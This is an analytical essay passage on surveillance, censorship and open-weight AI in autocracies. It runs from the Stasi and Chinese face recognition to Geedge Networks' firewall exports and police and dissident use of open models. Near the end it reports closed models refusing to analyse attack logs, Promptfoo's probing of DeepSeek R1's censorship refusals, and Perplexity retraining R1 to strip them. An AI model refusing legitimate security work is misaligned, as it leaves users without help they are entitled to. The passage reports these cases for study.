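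The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the lasting effects of this spying in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi had an office in each East German district, and some offices recruited informants more heavily than others. The economists compared places on either side of district borders, where living conditions were otherwise similar. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on places trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves.

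These results do not show whether the spying kept the regime in power. Distrust would have made it harder for East Germans to organise against the government, but a weaker economy would have given them more reason to. Some of the harm may have come from the Stasi's use of informers, since people who discover that a friend has informed on them may find it hard to trust anyone again. AI surveillance can read people's messages without recruiting their friends, so it might do less damage to the economy and society, which would make it more useful to a ruler.

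The Stasi had many informants but could not save the East German regime. Its officers knew the opposition groups well and warned the party leadership in 1989 that discontent was growing. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the large security force waiting there did not open fire. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in 1953, but this time the Soviet government kept them in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

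The East German regime fell because people would not use force to defend it, even though it knew a great deal about its opponents. Better surveillance alone might not have changed that. But a government with autonomous weapons would not need the consent of soldiers like those in Leipzig, and one that could read every message might have arrested the organisers much earlier. East Germany also depended on Soviet support, and China does not depend on any foreign power in that way. The East German regime lasted about 40 years, almost three times the median for autocracies since 1946, and the Stasi may have helped it last that long.

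### Does surveillance keep working?

A camera network can identify someone at a protest, but officials still have to act on that information. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes Han Zhang's research on this problem. Chinese police and neighbourhood workers are supposed to patrol and report trouble, but governments have historically found it hard to check whether they do. Zhang uses the term "two-layer panopticon" for a system in which the state watches its agents as well as its citizens. For example, a phone app could record whether an officer had walked his route. This could make lazy officers more reliable, but it might not make a frightened or sympathetic officer fire on a crowd.

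People may also get used to surveillance. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules because citizens watch themselves and one another. But Chen and Zhan expect this effect to fade as surveillance becomes familiar and people can better judge the risk of breaking a rule. Bentham's prisoners would also revise their sense of the risk if they broke a rule several times and nobody came. If the effect on protest fades too, studies that measure unrest soon after the police buy new software may overstate the software's long-term effect.

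A ruler who reminds people that he is watching them might turn them against him. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka use a survey experiment and interviews to study how people react when they learn about digital control. They point out that the authorities largely conceal this control and that propaganda makes it seem normal. Hiding surveillance may avoid resentment, but it also makes the surveillance less of a deterrent.

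The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities' use of AI had spread well beyond street cameras to censorship, policing, courts and prisons, though unevenly. The institute gets much of its money from the Australian government and has also received funding from the US State Department and arms manufacturers, so it has a reason to emphasise threats from China. Its report is useful evidence of what Chinese officials are trying to do, but a list of systems doesn't show how well they work. Because the spread has been uneven, researchers might be able to study this better by comparing places that adopted the same system at different times, as Xu did with the Golden Shield.

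### From fewer protests to permanent rule

Even a large reduction in protest would lengthen the typical dictatorship only a little. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, so they account for about 0.85 percentage points of the overall failure rate of 3.7% a year. If face recognition reduced that part of the risk by a quarter, as it did the effect of the weather on unrest in China, the median regime would last between 19 and 20 years instead of about 18. Even if surveillance prevented every successful uprising, the median would rise only to about 24 years, and a regime would have about a 6% chance of lasting a century.

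This may understate the benefit, because protests also contribute to other kinds of collapse. Some dictators hold fair elections only after mass protests, and a general may decide to stage a coup when he sees crowds in the streets. The more favourable estimate, from comparing different regimes, would give a median survival of about 28 years and a 9% chance of lasting a century. But to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would have to cut its yearly risk of collapse by about 98%, from 3.7% to 0.07%, and nobody has found an effect close to that.

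However, nobody has studied tools as powerful as the ones Amodei fears. The data on digital repression end in 2017, and the records of face-recognition purchases end in 2019, before language models could cheaply read a whole population's messages. Newer systems might prevent far more protests, or reveal conspiracies that older ones would have missed.

Researchers also know much less about how surveillance affects coups and succession than about how it affects protest. Frantz and colleagues point out that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online so that the leadership can monitor its officials. This may help the party remove a corrupt mayor, but learning which generals are preparing for Xi's death would require very different information.

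## Have phones, social media and encryption weakened autocracies?

Supporters of open development expect citizens to use new technology to defend themselves. Phones, social networks and encrypted messages are a good test of this, because people in autocracies have had them for much longer than capable AI models. Several studies find that these technologies lead more people to protest, but it is much harder to show that they bring down governments.

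### A social network and the Russian protests of 2011

In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary election set off protests across the country. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, the country's most popular social network, made those protests more likely. Cities with many VK users might have had younger or more rebellious residents anyway, so just comparing cities would not answer the question.

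The researchers addressed this by using VK's early history. Pavel Durov launched the site in 2006 and at first approved every account himself, mostly for people who had studied with him at Saint Petersburg State University. Friends and relatives in their home cities joined early too, giving VK a head start there that lasted until 2011. Two otherwise similar cities could therefore differ in VK use only because one had sent more students to the university in Durov's years. The researchers compared 625 cities by how many students each had sent in those years, adjusting for the numbers sent a few years earlier or later.

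"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" estimated that 10% more users of the social network VK in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

Those figures are less certain than they look. In 2023 the researchers published a correction, *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, because they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. The mistake affected two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated with each other, and when the analysis includes both, the students' home cities no longer predict VK use well enough to give a usable estimate. The researchers consider this a technical problem and prefer to use driving distances, which they say leaves all their results qualitatively unchanged.

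In another of the study's checks, 10% more users could raise the chance of a protest by about 2 to 21 percentage points. A simple comparison of cities, ignoring the students, gives only about 0.7. But even with the corrected distances, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have protests, while the number sent in earlier or later years showed no such link. VK probably did increase protest, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

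VK mainly helped people who were already angry to find each other. It does not seem to have led to protests by turning people against the government, since cities with more VK users gave the government's side more votes in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In a later chapter on the same research, Enikolopov and colleagues report that activists in almost every city with a protest set up a VK group where people could exchange practical details. Protests also tended to be smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. The split would make it harder to agree on a time and place, but it wouldn't keep anyone from hearing about the fraud, which people discussed on both sites.

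### Phones in Africa and mobile internet worldwide

Mobile phones had a similar effect in Africa, but only during economic downturns. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei studied the spread of 2G networks, which carry calls and text messages but very little internet. They compared small areas within the same country between 1998 and 2012. Because richer or more urban places might get both phones and protests sooner, they also used differences in how often lightning strikes, since lightning damages phone masts and slows the spread of coverage.

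*Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests rose 8% to 23% more in areas with full mobile phone coverage than in areas with none. The effect was especially strong in countries that were not democracies and where the state controlled the press. When the economy was doing well, phones made no difference. So phones seem to help people act on a grievance they already have, and a ruler who keeps living standards rising may have little to fear from them.

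3G, the next generation of networks, let people browse the web and watch videos on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched its spread to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, comparing regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

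In countries that censored the internet, the arrival of 3G had no effect on support for the government. People there still got online, so the difference probably came from what they could read. Where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone, 3G reduced its support more than elsewhere. A government could therefore censor the internet to avoid losing support and still keep the economic benefits of mobile access.

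Countries that censor the internet may also have other traits that protect their governments, such as more capable officials. Guriev and colleagues found no link between internet censorship and how educated a country's political leaders were, which is some evidence against this explanation. They also found that 2G did not reduce confidence in governments. This is compatible with the African results, because a determined minority can organise a protest by text message without changing what most people think.

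### Uncensored internet for Beijing students

Censorship might work only because people cannot get past it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,400 students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. They gave about two-thirds of the students 18 months of free access to software that opened blocked websites. During the first four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small prizes.

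Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that fewer than 5% of students used the software to read foreign news without encouragement. Those who had both the software and the encouragement came to spend an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of the New York Times, and kept reading after the prizes stopped. They trusted the Chinese government about 21% less than students who had not been exposed to uncensored news. They were also 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, so some of the people whose views changed most might leave the country.

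The news also spread little between roommates. When a student who read foreign news learned of a sensitive event, a roommate who did not read it was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Suppose a million students got the software and 50,000 of them read foreign news. If each reader had one roommate who didn't, about 6,350 more people would hear of a given event, and almost 95% of the million would still not know. Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people had uncensored access.

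These were students at a calm time, and demand for uncensored news can change quickly. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (2022), Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues found that the first outbreak led many people in China to bypass censorship in search of news. They also read about unrelated subjects that the government had hidden for years. Circumvention software may therefore matter a great deal when a regime is most vulnerable, even if hardly anyone uses it in a normal year.

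### More protests, but not more revolutions

A protest threatens a regime only if it persuades soldiers, officials or voters to abandon the ruler. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months after the Russian protests began, and parliament then sharply raised the fines for unauthorised demonstrations. Enikolopov and colleagues caution that the protests surprised the government, and that a government which expects social media to help protesters can respond with censorship.

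The Russian government also acted against VK itself. Durov said that in December 2013 the security service demanded information about people who ran VK groups supporting the protests in Ukraine, and that he refused. By April 2014 he had sold his shares and lost his job. Less than three years after the earlier protests that VK had helped organise, all of it belonged to a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire close to the Kremlin. The police later prosecuted people for what they posted on VK.

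*The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), by Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød, suggests that the Russian case was unusual. The two political scientists compared cities in more than 60 autocracies, using measurements of internet traffic to estimate how many people were online in each city. Protests were less likely to start in cities with more internet use. But once a protest had begun, the internet helped it continue and spread to other cities. One explanation is that a government can censor and watch people in a quiet month, but can't keep up when thousands of people are posting about a march already under way.

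*Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, looked directly at changes of government and found no sign that the internet moved autocracies towards democracy. It also found that the regimes most determined to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet, which suggests that those rulers expected to control it.

Protest movements have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reports that 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. If a technology increased the number of campaigns by half while the success rate fell that much, 100 campaigns with 65 successes would become 150 with at most 51. Chenoweth thinks digital organising may be partly responsible for the decline.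 It lets people fill a square within days, before they have built an organisation that can run a long strike or negotiate with generals, and it helps the police identify protesters.

Malaysia is a better example for the optimists. In the 1990s its government promised not to censor the internet, in order to attract technology companies, though it kept control of the main newspapers and broadcasters. Guriev and colleagues cite research by Luke Miner which found that high-speed internet helped end the ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. The coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament in 2008, then lost power in the 2018 election. Unlike the Beijing students, Malaysians who changed their minds could vote the government out.

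### Encryption after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that American and British agencies were collecting huge amounts of internet traffic. They could do this partly because most web pages and messages were sent unencrypted, so anyone with access to the right cable could read them.

Companies and volunteers responded by encrypting far more traffic. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving websites free encryption certificates in December 2015. The encrypted share of page loads rose from about 40% then to 81% by early 2020. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for its billion users. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can unlock a message, so WhatsApp cannot read it or hand it to the police.

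This is close to what supporters of step-by-step adjustment hope for. People learned of a danger, and within three years a billion of them had a defence. Most only had to update an app. But the companies had unusual freedom to act, because they controlled their own software and were in a country where selling strong encryption was legal. They also wanted to win back customers' trust.

Governments responded with court orders and legislation. In February 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after paying someone else to break in. That year Britain passed a law letting ministers secretly order companies to remove encryption. In January 2025 it used this law to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted backups. A month later, Apple withdrew the feature from British customers instead of weakening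 it. Americans could still use it, so the protection now depended on which country's law applied.

Governments could also break into the phone itself, where messages are readable. The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments spyware called Pegasus for this purpose. Such spyware existed before Snowden, but it became more valuable as other methods stopped working. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with suspicious links and sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto. The links would have installed Pegasus. Apple fixed the flaws that Pegasus relied on about ten days after the researchers reported them.

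The defence worked, but police still arrested Mansoor at home the following March, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

In spring 2019, attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to send NSO's Pegasus spyware to about 1,400 phones. WhatsApp fixed the flaw within days of finding it and sued NSO that October. An American jury did not award damages until 2025, when the judge also forbade NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

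Encryption made spying on everyone much more expensive. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged governments $650,000 to break into ten iPhones, plus a set-up fee. At $65,000 a phone, spying on 1.4 billion people would cost $91 trillion. Once the state has their messages, having a small language model read them would cost about $360 million a year. A government can still afford Pegasus for a few hundred leading opponents. If it has enough control over people's daily lives, it can also avoid the expense. In 2017, police in Xinjiang ordered residents to install a monitoring app and stopped people in the street to check their phones.

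### The Great Firewall and its opponents

China filters the internet with the Great Firewall. A few state-controlled companies run the connections to the rest of the world, so censors can inspect traffic as it crosses the border. Circumvention tools send a user's traffic to a server abroad, which fetches the blocked page. They try to make this traffic look harmless.

In September 2009, just before the sixtieth anniversary of the People's Republic, Chinese censors blocked the public addresses of Tor, a volunteer network that hides what its users are reading. Tor's developers gave out unlisted addresses instead. By March 2010 the censors had found and blocked most of these too, probably by requesting them like any other user.

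In late 2011 the censors began connecting to suspicious servers to check whether they responded like Tor servers. In February 2012 Tor's developers released software that disguised its traffic, at first mainly for users in Iran. By 2014 they had a version in which the server did not respond unless the connecting computer had a secret key.

A Chinese programmer had meanwhile published another tool, Shadowsocks, which made traffic look like random data. In August 2015 he said the police had told him to stop working on it, and he removed the code. Because he had published it openly, other people already had copies and kept developing it. In November 2021 censors started blocking much of the traffic that looked too random, as Mingshi Wu and colleagues describe in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023). The researchers worked out the censors' rules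 and shared them with the developers, who began changing their tools within a few months.

Neither the censors nor the people evading them have won this technical contest. Censors could end it by blocking all encrypted traffic to foreign countries, but Chinese banks, exporters and scientists need that traffic. Sudden censorship can also backfire. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in 2018 that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to bypass the block and then joined Twitter and Facebook, which were also blocked.

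The Chinese government does not need to block these tools completely, though, because most people won't bother with them if they are a nuisance to use, as the Beijing experiment suggests. It can also pressure the companies that distribute them. In July 2017 Apple removed many circumvention apps from its Chinese app store because they lacked a government licence, and in 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Signal on the government's orders. iPhone owners in China could not easily install such apps any other way.

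Foreign companies can weaken a defence against censorship even when no dictator orders them to. When Egypt blocked the encrypted messaging app Signal in December 2016, Signal's developers disguised the app's traffic as visits to Google within days, so Egypt could not block it without also blocking Google. In April 2018 Google and Amazon ended support for this method, which they had never intended to offer, and Signal could no longer use it in any country.

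### How Russia caught up

Russia began with much less control over its network than China did. In April 2018 it tried to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram kept moving to new internet addresses at Amazon and Google, and the censors blocked millions of the two companies' addresses, which disrupted unrelated shops and banks. Telegram stayed available, and the government lifted the ban in June 2020.

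Russia has increased its control over what people can use online. A law that took effect in November 2019 required internet providers to install filtering equipment that the state controls directly. In September 2021 the government threatened to prosecute local employees of Apple and Google unless the companies removed an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Both companies removed it as voting began. In 2025 Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram and required sellers to install a state-backed messaging app, Max, on new phones.

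### Turning off the network

A government that cannot filter a network well enough can turn it off. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Many were in India, so elected governments use them too.

Shutdowns do not always save a regime. Egypt's government cut off internet access in almost the whole country on 28 January 2011 and restored it five days later, but President Hosni Mubarak still fell on 11 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that the shutdown helped spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government shut down the internet in July 2024 during student protests. She fled the country on 5 August, after the army decided not to fire on the crowds.

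In November 2019, a day after protests over fuel prices began, Iran's government cut off nearly all international internet traffic. It kept it off for about a week while security forces fired on protesters and killed hundreds of people. Iran had spent years building a domestic network so that banks and government offices could keep working without the outside world. This makes a shutdown less disruptive, so the government can keep it going for longer.

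It used the same method on a larger scale in January 2026. Protests over the collapse of the currency had started on 28 December. On 8 January the government cut almost all internet access and disrupted phone calls, and most people stayed offline for more than two weeks. Some of the worst killing took place in the first days of the shutdown, when protesters could hardly find out what was happening in other cities.

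Some Iranians got online through Starlink, a satellite internet service whose dishes smugglers had been bringing into the country since the protests of 2022. Their videos were among the first evidence of the killings to reach the outside world. But more than three years of smuggling had given access to only a small part of a population of about 90 million, while the government took 11 days to decide on the shutdown. Owning a dish was also a crime, and the government reportedly jammed the signal.

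### What the defenders needed

The time between moves varied from days to years.

| Move | Response | Time taken | Who controlled the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden's disclosures, June 2013 | WhatsApp encrypts all messages, April 2016 | 34 months | A company free to change its own app |
| WhatsApp's encryption, April 2016 | Pegasus attack through WhatsApp calls, spring 2019 | About 3 years | A spyware company and its government customers |
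| Egypt blocks Signal, December 2016 | Signal disguises its traffic | Days | Google and Amazon, which later ended the method |
| China blocks random-looking traffic, November 2021 | Developers alter their tools | A few months | Developers abroad, though the state ran the network |
| Russia fails to block Telegram, April 2018 | Law on state filtering equipment takes effect, November 2019 | 19 months | The Russian state |
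| Protests begin in Iran, 28 December 2025 | Nationwide shutdown, 8 January 2026 | 11 days | The Iranian state |

The defenders were often at least as fast as the governments. Apple and WhatsApp repaired flaws in days, and volunteers kept up with the world's best-funded censors for more than a decade. The defenders lost when the state could arrest users, replace a company's owner, threaten its staff or shut off the internet. Step-by-step adjustment therefore seems to work where the people building and using the defences are legally and physically free to act. WhatsApp's engineers in California had that freedom and Malaysian voters had some of it, but Mansoor did not.

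Openness gave the defenders some of that room. Shadowsocks survived because its author could not recall the copies people already had, whereas VK's new owners took control of the whole network. A downloaded open-weight AI model would be just as hard to recall, but during an internet shutdown its user could not use it to find out whether people in the next city were marching.

Governments can also use the time between new technologies to prepare. After the 2011 protests, the Russian government needed about eight years to put the main social network under a friendly owner, pass a law on filtering and get the equipment to enforce it. If these technologies had spread more slowly, Russians would have had longer to learn how to use them, but the government might have had its filters ready before the first protest.

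## Who gains when surveillance systems and open AI models spread?

A government that wants to watch its citizens more closely can buy a finished system, including cameras or filtering equipment, software, and engineers to install it. It can also download an open-weight AI model for free and build its own tools with it. Citizens can download the same model, but opposition groups can't buy a national camera network. Exports of finished systems therefore mostly strengthen governments, and any benefit to citizens has to come from the spread of the models.

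### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for face recognition software from 2008 to 2021, drawn from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold surveillance AI to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

Democracies also buy a lot of surveillance technology. Mature democracies made an average of 18 deals, about twice as many as autocracies and weak democracies, probably because they are richer. But they made fewer deals with Chinese suppliers (1.6 against 2.2) and more with American ones (2.4 against 0.8).

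China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for the pattern in 16 other categories of goods, such as those used in robotics and genomics. American exports showed no such bias. The researchers included the other goods to check whether China simply exports more advanced technology of every kind to undemocratic countries.

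Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, but it fits the behaviour of Chinese police, who also buy face recognition after protests. Mature democracies did not react to unrest this way, and unrest did not lead autocracies to buy more from the United States. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to purchases of Chinese AI.

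Between the mid-2000s and about 2020, election quality fell more in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. A ruler trying to tighten his control might buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Elections also deteriorated in countries that bought American systems during high unrest, though that estimate is less precise.

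Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little or none. With only six new democracies in total, the difference could be due to chance. If the purchases had no effect, at most one of the six would be among the heavy buyers about 11% of the time.

### Geedge Networks and its customers

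A leak in 2025 revealed how one exporter, Geedge Networks, works. Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company in 2018 to sell a commercial version of the firewall. Journalists and human rights groups spent almost a year studying about 100,000 of the company's internal documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

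Geedge is a small company. Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta’s partners in digital surveillance and censorship* puts Geedge's 2021 revenue at $18.5 million, less than the median price of the Chinese deals in Beraja and colleagues' data, though only a few of those deals have a known price. But Geedge works closely with MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

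Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, runs inside internet providers' networks and examines their traffic. It can recognise more than 1,000 applications and block any of them. When it can't decrypt a message, it can still record who connected to which service and when. Other Geedge software lets officials search those records, for example to find everyone who has used a circumvention tool.

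| Customer or test site | When it began | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | About 2019 | Geedge's first foreign government customer |
| Ethiopia | About 2021 | Detection of social unrest after the Tigray war broke out |
| Myanmar | Pilot in June to November 2022 | Equipment in 26 data centres and a list of 55 apps to block first |
| Pakistan | 2023 | Replacement of a Canadian supplier, Sandvine, on Sandvine's existing hardware |
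| Xinjiang, China | 2022 | Maps of people's relationships, and alerts when a target changes SIM card or enters a certain area |
| Jiangsu, China | Not known | A system to detect scams |

Geedge also ran a project in the Chinese province of Fujian, but the documents contain little about it. A presentation to the IETF, an organisation that sets internet standards, mentions one more foreign customer, which nobody has identified.

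The system in Myanmar is the best documented. The army seized power there in February 2021, and Geedge's technicians arrived the following year. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) found that 13 telecommunications companies had helped install the system. Officials can locate a phone in real time from the mobile mast it is using, and they control the whole system from two command centres. The country has 33.4 million internet users.

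However, *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reported that there was still no direct evidence that the Geedge system had helped the junta find activists. The junta already had simpler ways to find them that needed no AI, such as phone records. Justice For Myanmar cites leaked documents showing that the Norwegian company Telenor, which ran a mobile network there at the time, gave the junta data on customers or blocked their phones, affecting 1,300 people. Investigators have linked the company's data to the arrest of two democracy activists, Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, whom the junta later executed.

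### What each new customer adds

Geedge's customers decide what to block, using a program that requires little technical skill. They also contribute to a shared list of servers that people use to get around censorship. If officials in Pakistan discover such a server, Geedge can add it to the block list in Myanmar almost immediately. The volunteers who maintain circumvention tools have long benefited from sharing code across borders, and the shared list gives censors a similar advantage.

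Openness has also helped Geedge by giving it free software to build on. Tong and Cai found that its products rely on programs such as ClickHouse, a database, and Grafana, which draws charts. The people who wrote these programs may not know that Geedge uses them, and would probably object if they did.

The customers give up some control in return. Global Voices reports that Geedge's employees manage the systems remotely from China, and that students at MESA Lab had access to data about the customers' internet users. Geedge's software licences also expire. A dictator who buys such a system gives a foreign company, and perhaps the Chinese government, a way to learn about his country or put pressure on him.

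### Predicting dissent with too few chips

Geedge also wanted to find opponents before they had done anything. Minutes and progress reports from its research teams describe plans to have language models combine each person's movements, contacts and browsing into a profile. *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says the aim was to predict what people the company considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom. It also says that it is unclear how well this works, and that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hoped.

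A shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, held the project back. The 2024 documents discuss "GPU limitations". The researchers then moved towards knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people and the links between them. These need much less computing power than a language model. The researchers also looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia A800 chips they already had. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with American export rules, but it no longer complied after the United States tightened those rules in October 2023.

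Benson and Goldstein conclude that export controls slowed Geedge, and they want the United States to tighten them again. The timing is consistent with their conclusion, but Chinese companies' demand for chips was also growing quickly, so Geedge might have run short even without the controls. The documents also end in 2024, before cheaper models appeared.

The shortage seems to limit Geedge's plans more than its current business. In June 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that, according to American officials, Geedge has enough chips for its current products, but the most ambitious version of its prediction system would probably need more advanced chips than China can get. The officials expected the problem to get worse if Geedge added phone calls or surveillance video.

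Analyzing video takes far more computing power than analyzing text. By a rough calculation, about 8,100 modern chips could process the 14 trillion tokens that 1.4 billion people might produce in a day. If a model instead processed one picture a second from each of China's 400 million or so cameras, at 250 tokens a picture, it would have to handle about 8,600 trillion tokens a day, more than 600 times as many, which would take about 5 million chips. In practice, the police would use simpler software to pick out faces and send only a few pictures to the larger model. So a shortage of chips could limit how much a state understands of what its cameras record, while leaving it able to read its citizens' messages.

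### Venezuela's six layers

In September 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published a study of Venezuela, which has bought Chinese surveillance technology for about two decades. Global Voices' *Warning Signals* (2026) describes the six layers ASPI identified: telecommunications, digital identity, central databases, video surveillance, internet control, and now analytics and AI.

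The identity part of Venezuela's surveillance system is built around the Carnet de la Patria, or Homeland Card, which people use to claim social benefits. In January 2023 it had 21.8 million registered users, about three-quarters of the population. A government with a card like this depends less on police, because it can threaten to cut off people's food or pensions instead of arresting them.

In July 2025 Venezuela signed a memorandum with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. iFlytek sells software that can identify a speaker by comparing a recording with a database of voices, and has supplied it to police in Xinjiang. ASPI fears that Venezuela could combine this software with the cameras and the identity card. The police could then identify an anonymous caller from an intercepted call and follow her through the streets before she attended a protest.

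Most of this has not happened yet. ASPI found the existing system fragmented, unevenly installed and technically limited. The government bought its parts under separate contracts, and they are only partly connected. The full text of the memorandum is secret. ANKASAM's *China-Venezuela Artificial Intelligence Partnership*, an analysis from a Turkish research centre, says iFlytek will work on healthcare, education and agriculture. But Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026) reports that Venezuelan officials have publicly said they intend to use Chinese AI for security and surveillance.

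The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study. The director of a Venezuelan group that monitors digital repression contributed to it. The study's warnings about the future are less certain than its account of what Venezuela has already bought.

President Nicolás Maduro's surveillance system did not prevent American forces from capturing him in January 2026. But United Nations investigators found that the surveillance infrastructure was still in place after Delcy Rodríguez, who had negotiated the iFlytek agreement as vice-president, became interim president with American support. A new ruler can thus inherit the previous one's cameras and files.

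### How police use open models

Governments can also build surveillance tools from models that anyone can download. In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a group of users, probably in China, who were using ChatGPT to write and debug a program meant to search sites such as X, Facebook and Telegram for calls to protest about human rights in China. The users claimed that their findings went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The program appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

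OpenAI could ban these users from ChatGPT, but Meta had no way to stop them from using Llama. OpenAI discovered the program only because the people building it had asked ChatGPT for help. If they had used Llama for everything, probably no company would have noticed, so there may be many more such programs than anyone has documented.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had described using Llama for "intelligence policing", to help officers process large amounts of data. According to Business Standard, China's public security bureaus are racing to use the open-weight model DeepSeek for predictive policing. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* cites a report that Moscow State University is using open Western AI technology in its work on drones and cryptography.

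China could probably manage without foreign open models because it has its own AI companies. The Human Rights Foundation says the state is developing language models to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and StratNews Global reports that China is also exploring whether these models could track members of those minorities abroad. Open models would make more difference to a government like Myanmar's, which could not train a capable model itself. But such a government may also lack the engineers to build a working system around a free model, which would be a reason to keep buying from companies like Geedge.

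### How journalists and dissidents use them

Open models are most useful to citizens who can't trust a supplier or depend on its permission. In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to analyse its attack logs because closed models refused to. Hugging Face ran the model itself, so it also avoided sharing the logs with other companies.

Journalists have a similar reason to use open models. In 2022 OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. The journalist Peter Sterne and the engineer Christina Warren soon used it to develop Stage Whisper, a free transcription program for reporters. A reporter who runs such a program on her own computer can transcribe an interview with a secret source without sending the recording to a company.

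The Geedge leak is another example of work that suits an open model. *Geedge & MESA Leak*, by GFW Report, a group that studies Chinese censorship, advises people to open the files only on an isolated computer without internet access, because the files might expose them to surveillance. This rules out online AI services, but a downloaded model could process the documents on the isolated computer. If each of the 100,000 documents had 1,500 tokens and a home computer processed 1,000 tokens a second, the work would take about 42 hours. People would still have to check what the model found, but they could start with the most promising documents.

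Dissidents have also tried to use face recognition against the police. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, Colin Cheung helped build a tool to identify officers from photographs he found online. The New York Times reported that police later arrested him and held his face in front of his phone to try to unlock it. He gave up the project. In 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian living in the United States, demonstrated software he said could identify masked riot police in Belarus. Both men had technology similar to what the police had, but Maximov was much safer because he was abroad.

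Some of the most helpful tools do not need open weights. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists who feared arrest had two computer-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama, read their news reports. The journalists needed anonymity more than control over the model.

### Censorship inside the model

Many of the best open models come from China, where the law requires AI services to follow the Communist Party's line. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) tested Chinese models and traced how their censorship distorts information. In January 2025 the software company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused to answer about 85% of them.

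Because R1's weights are open, other people can try to remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on censored topics. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 of these topics, then collected 40,000 prompts about them. Few dissidents could do this themselves, but anyone can download the retrained model.

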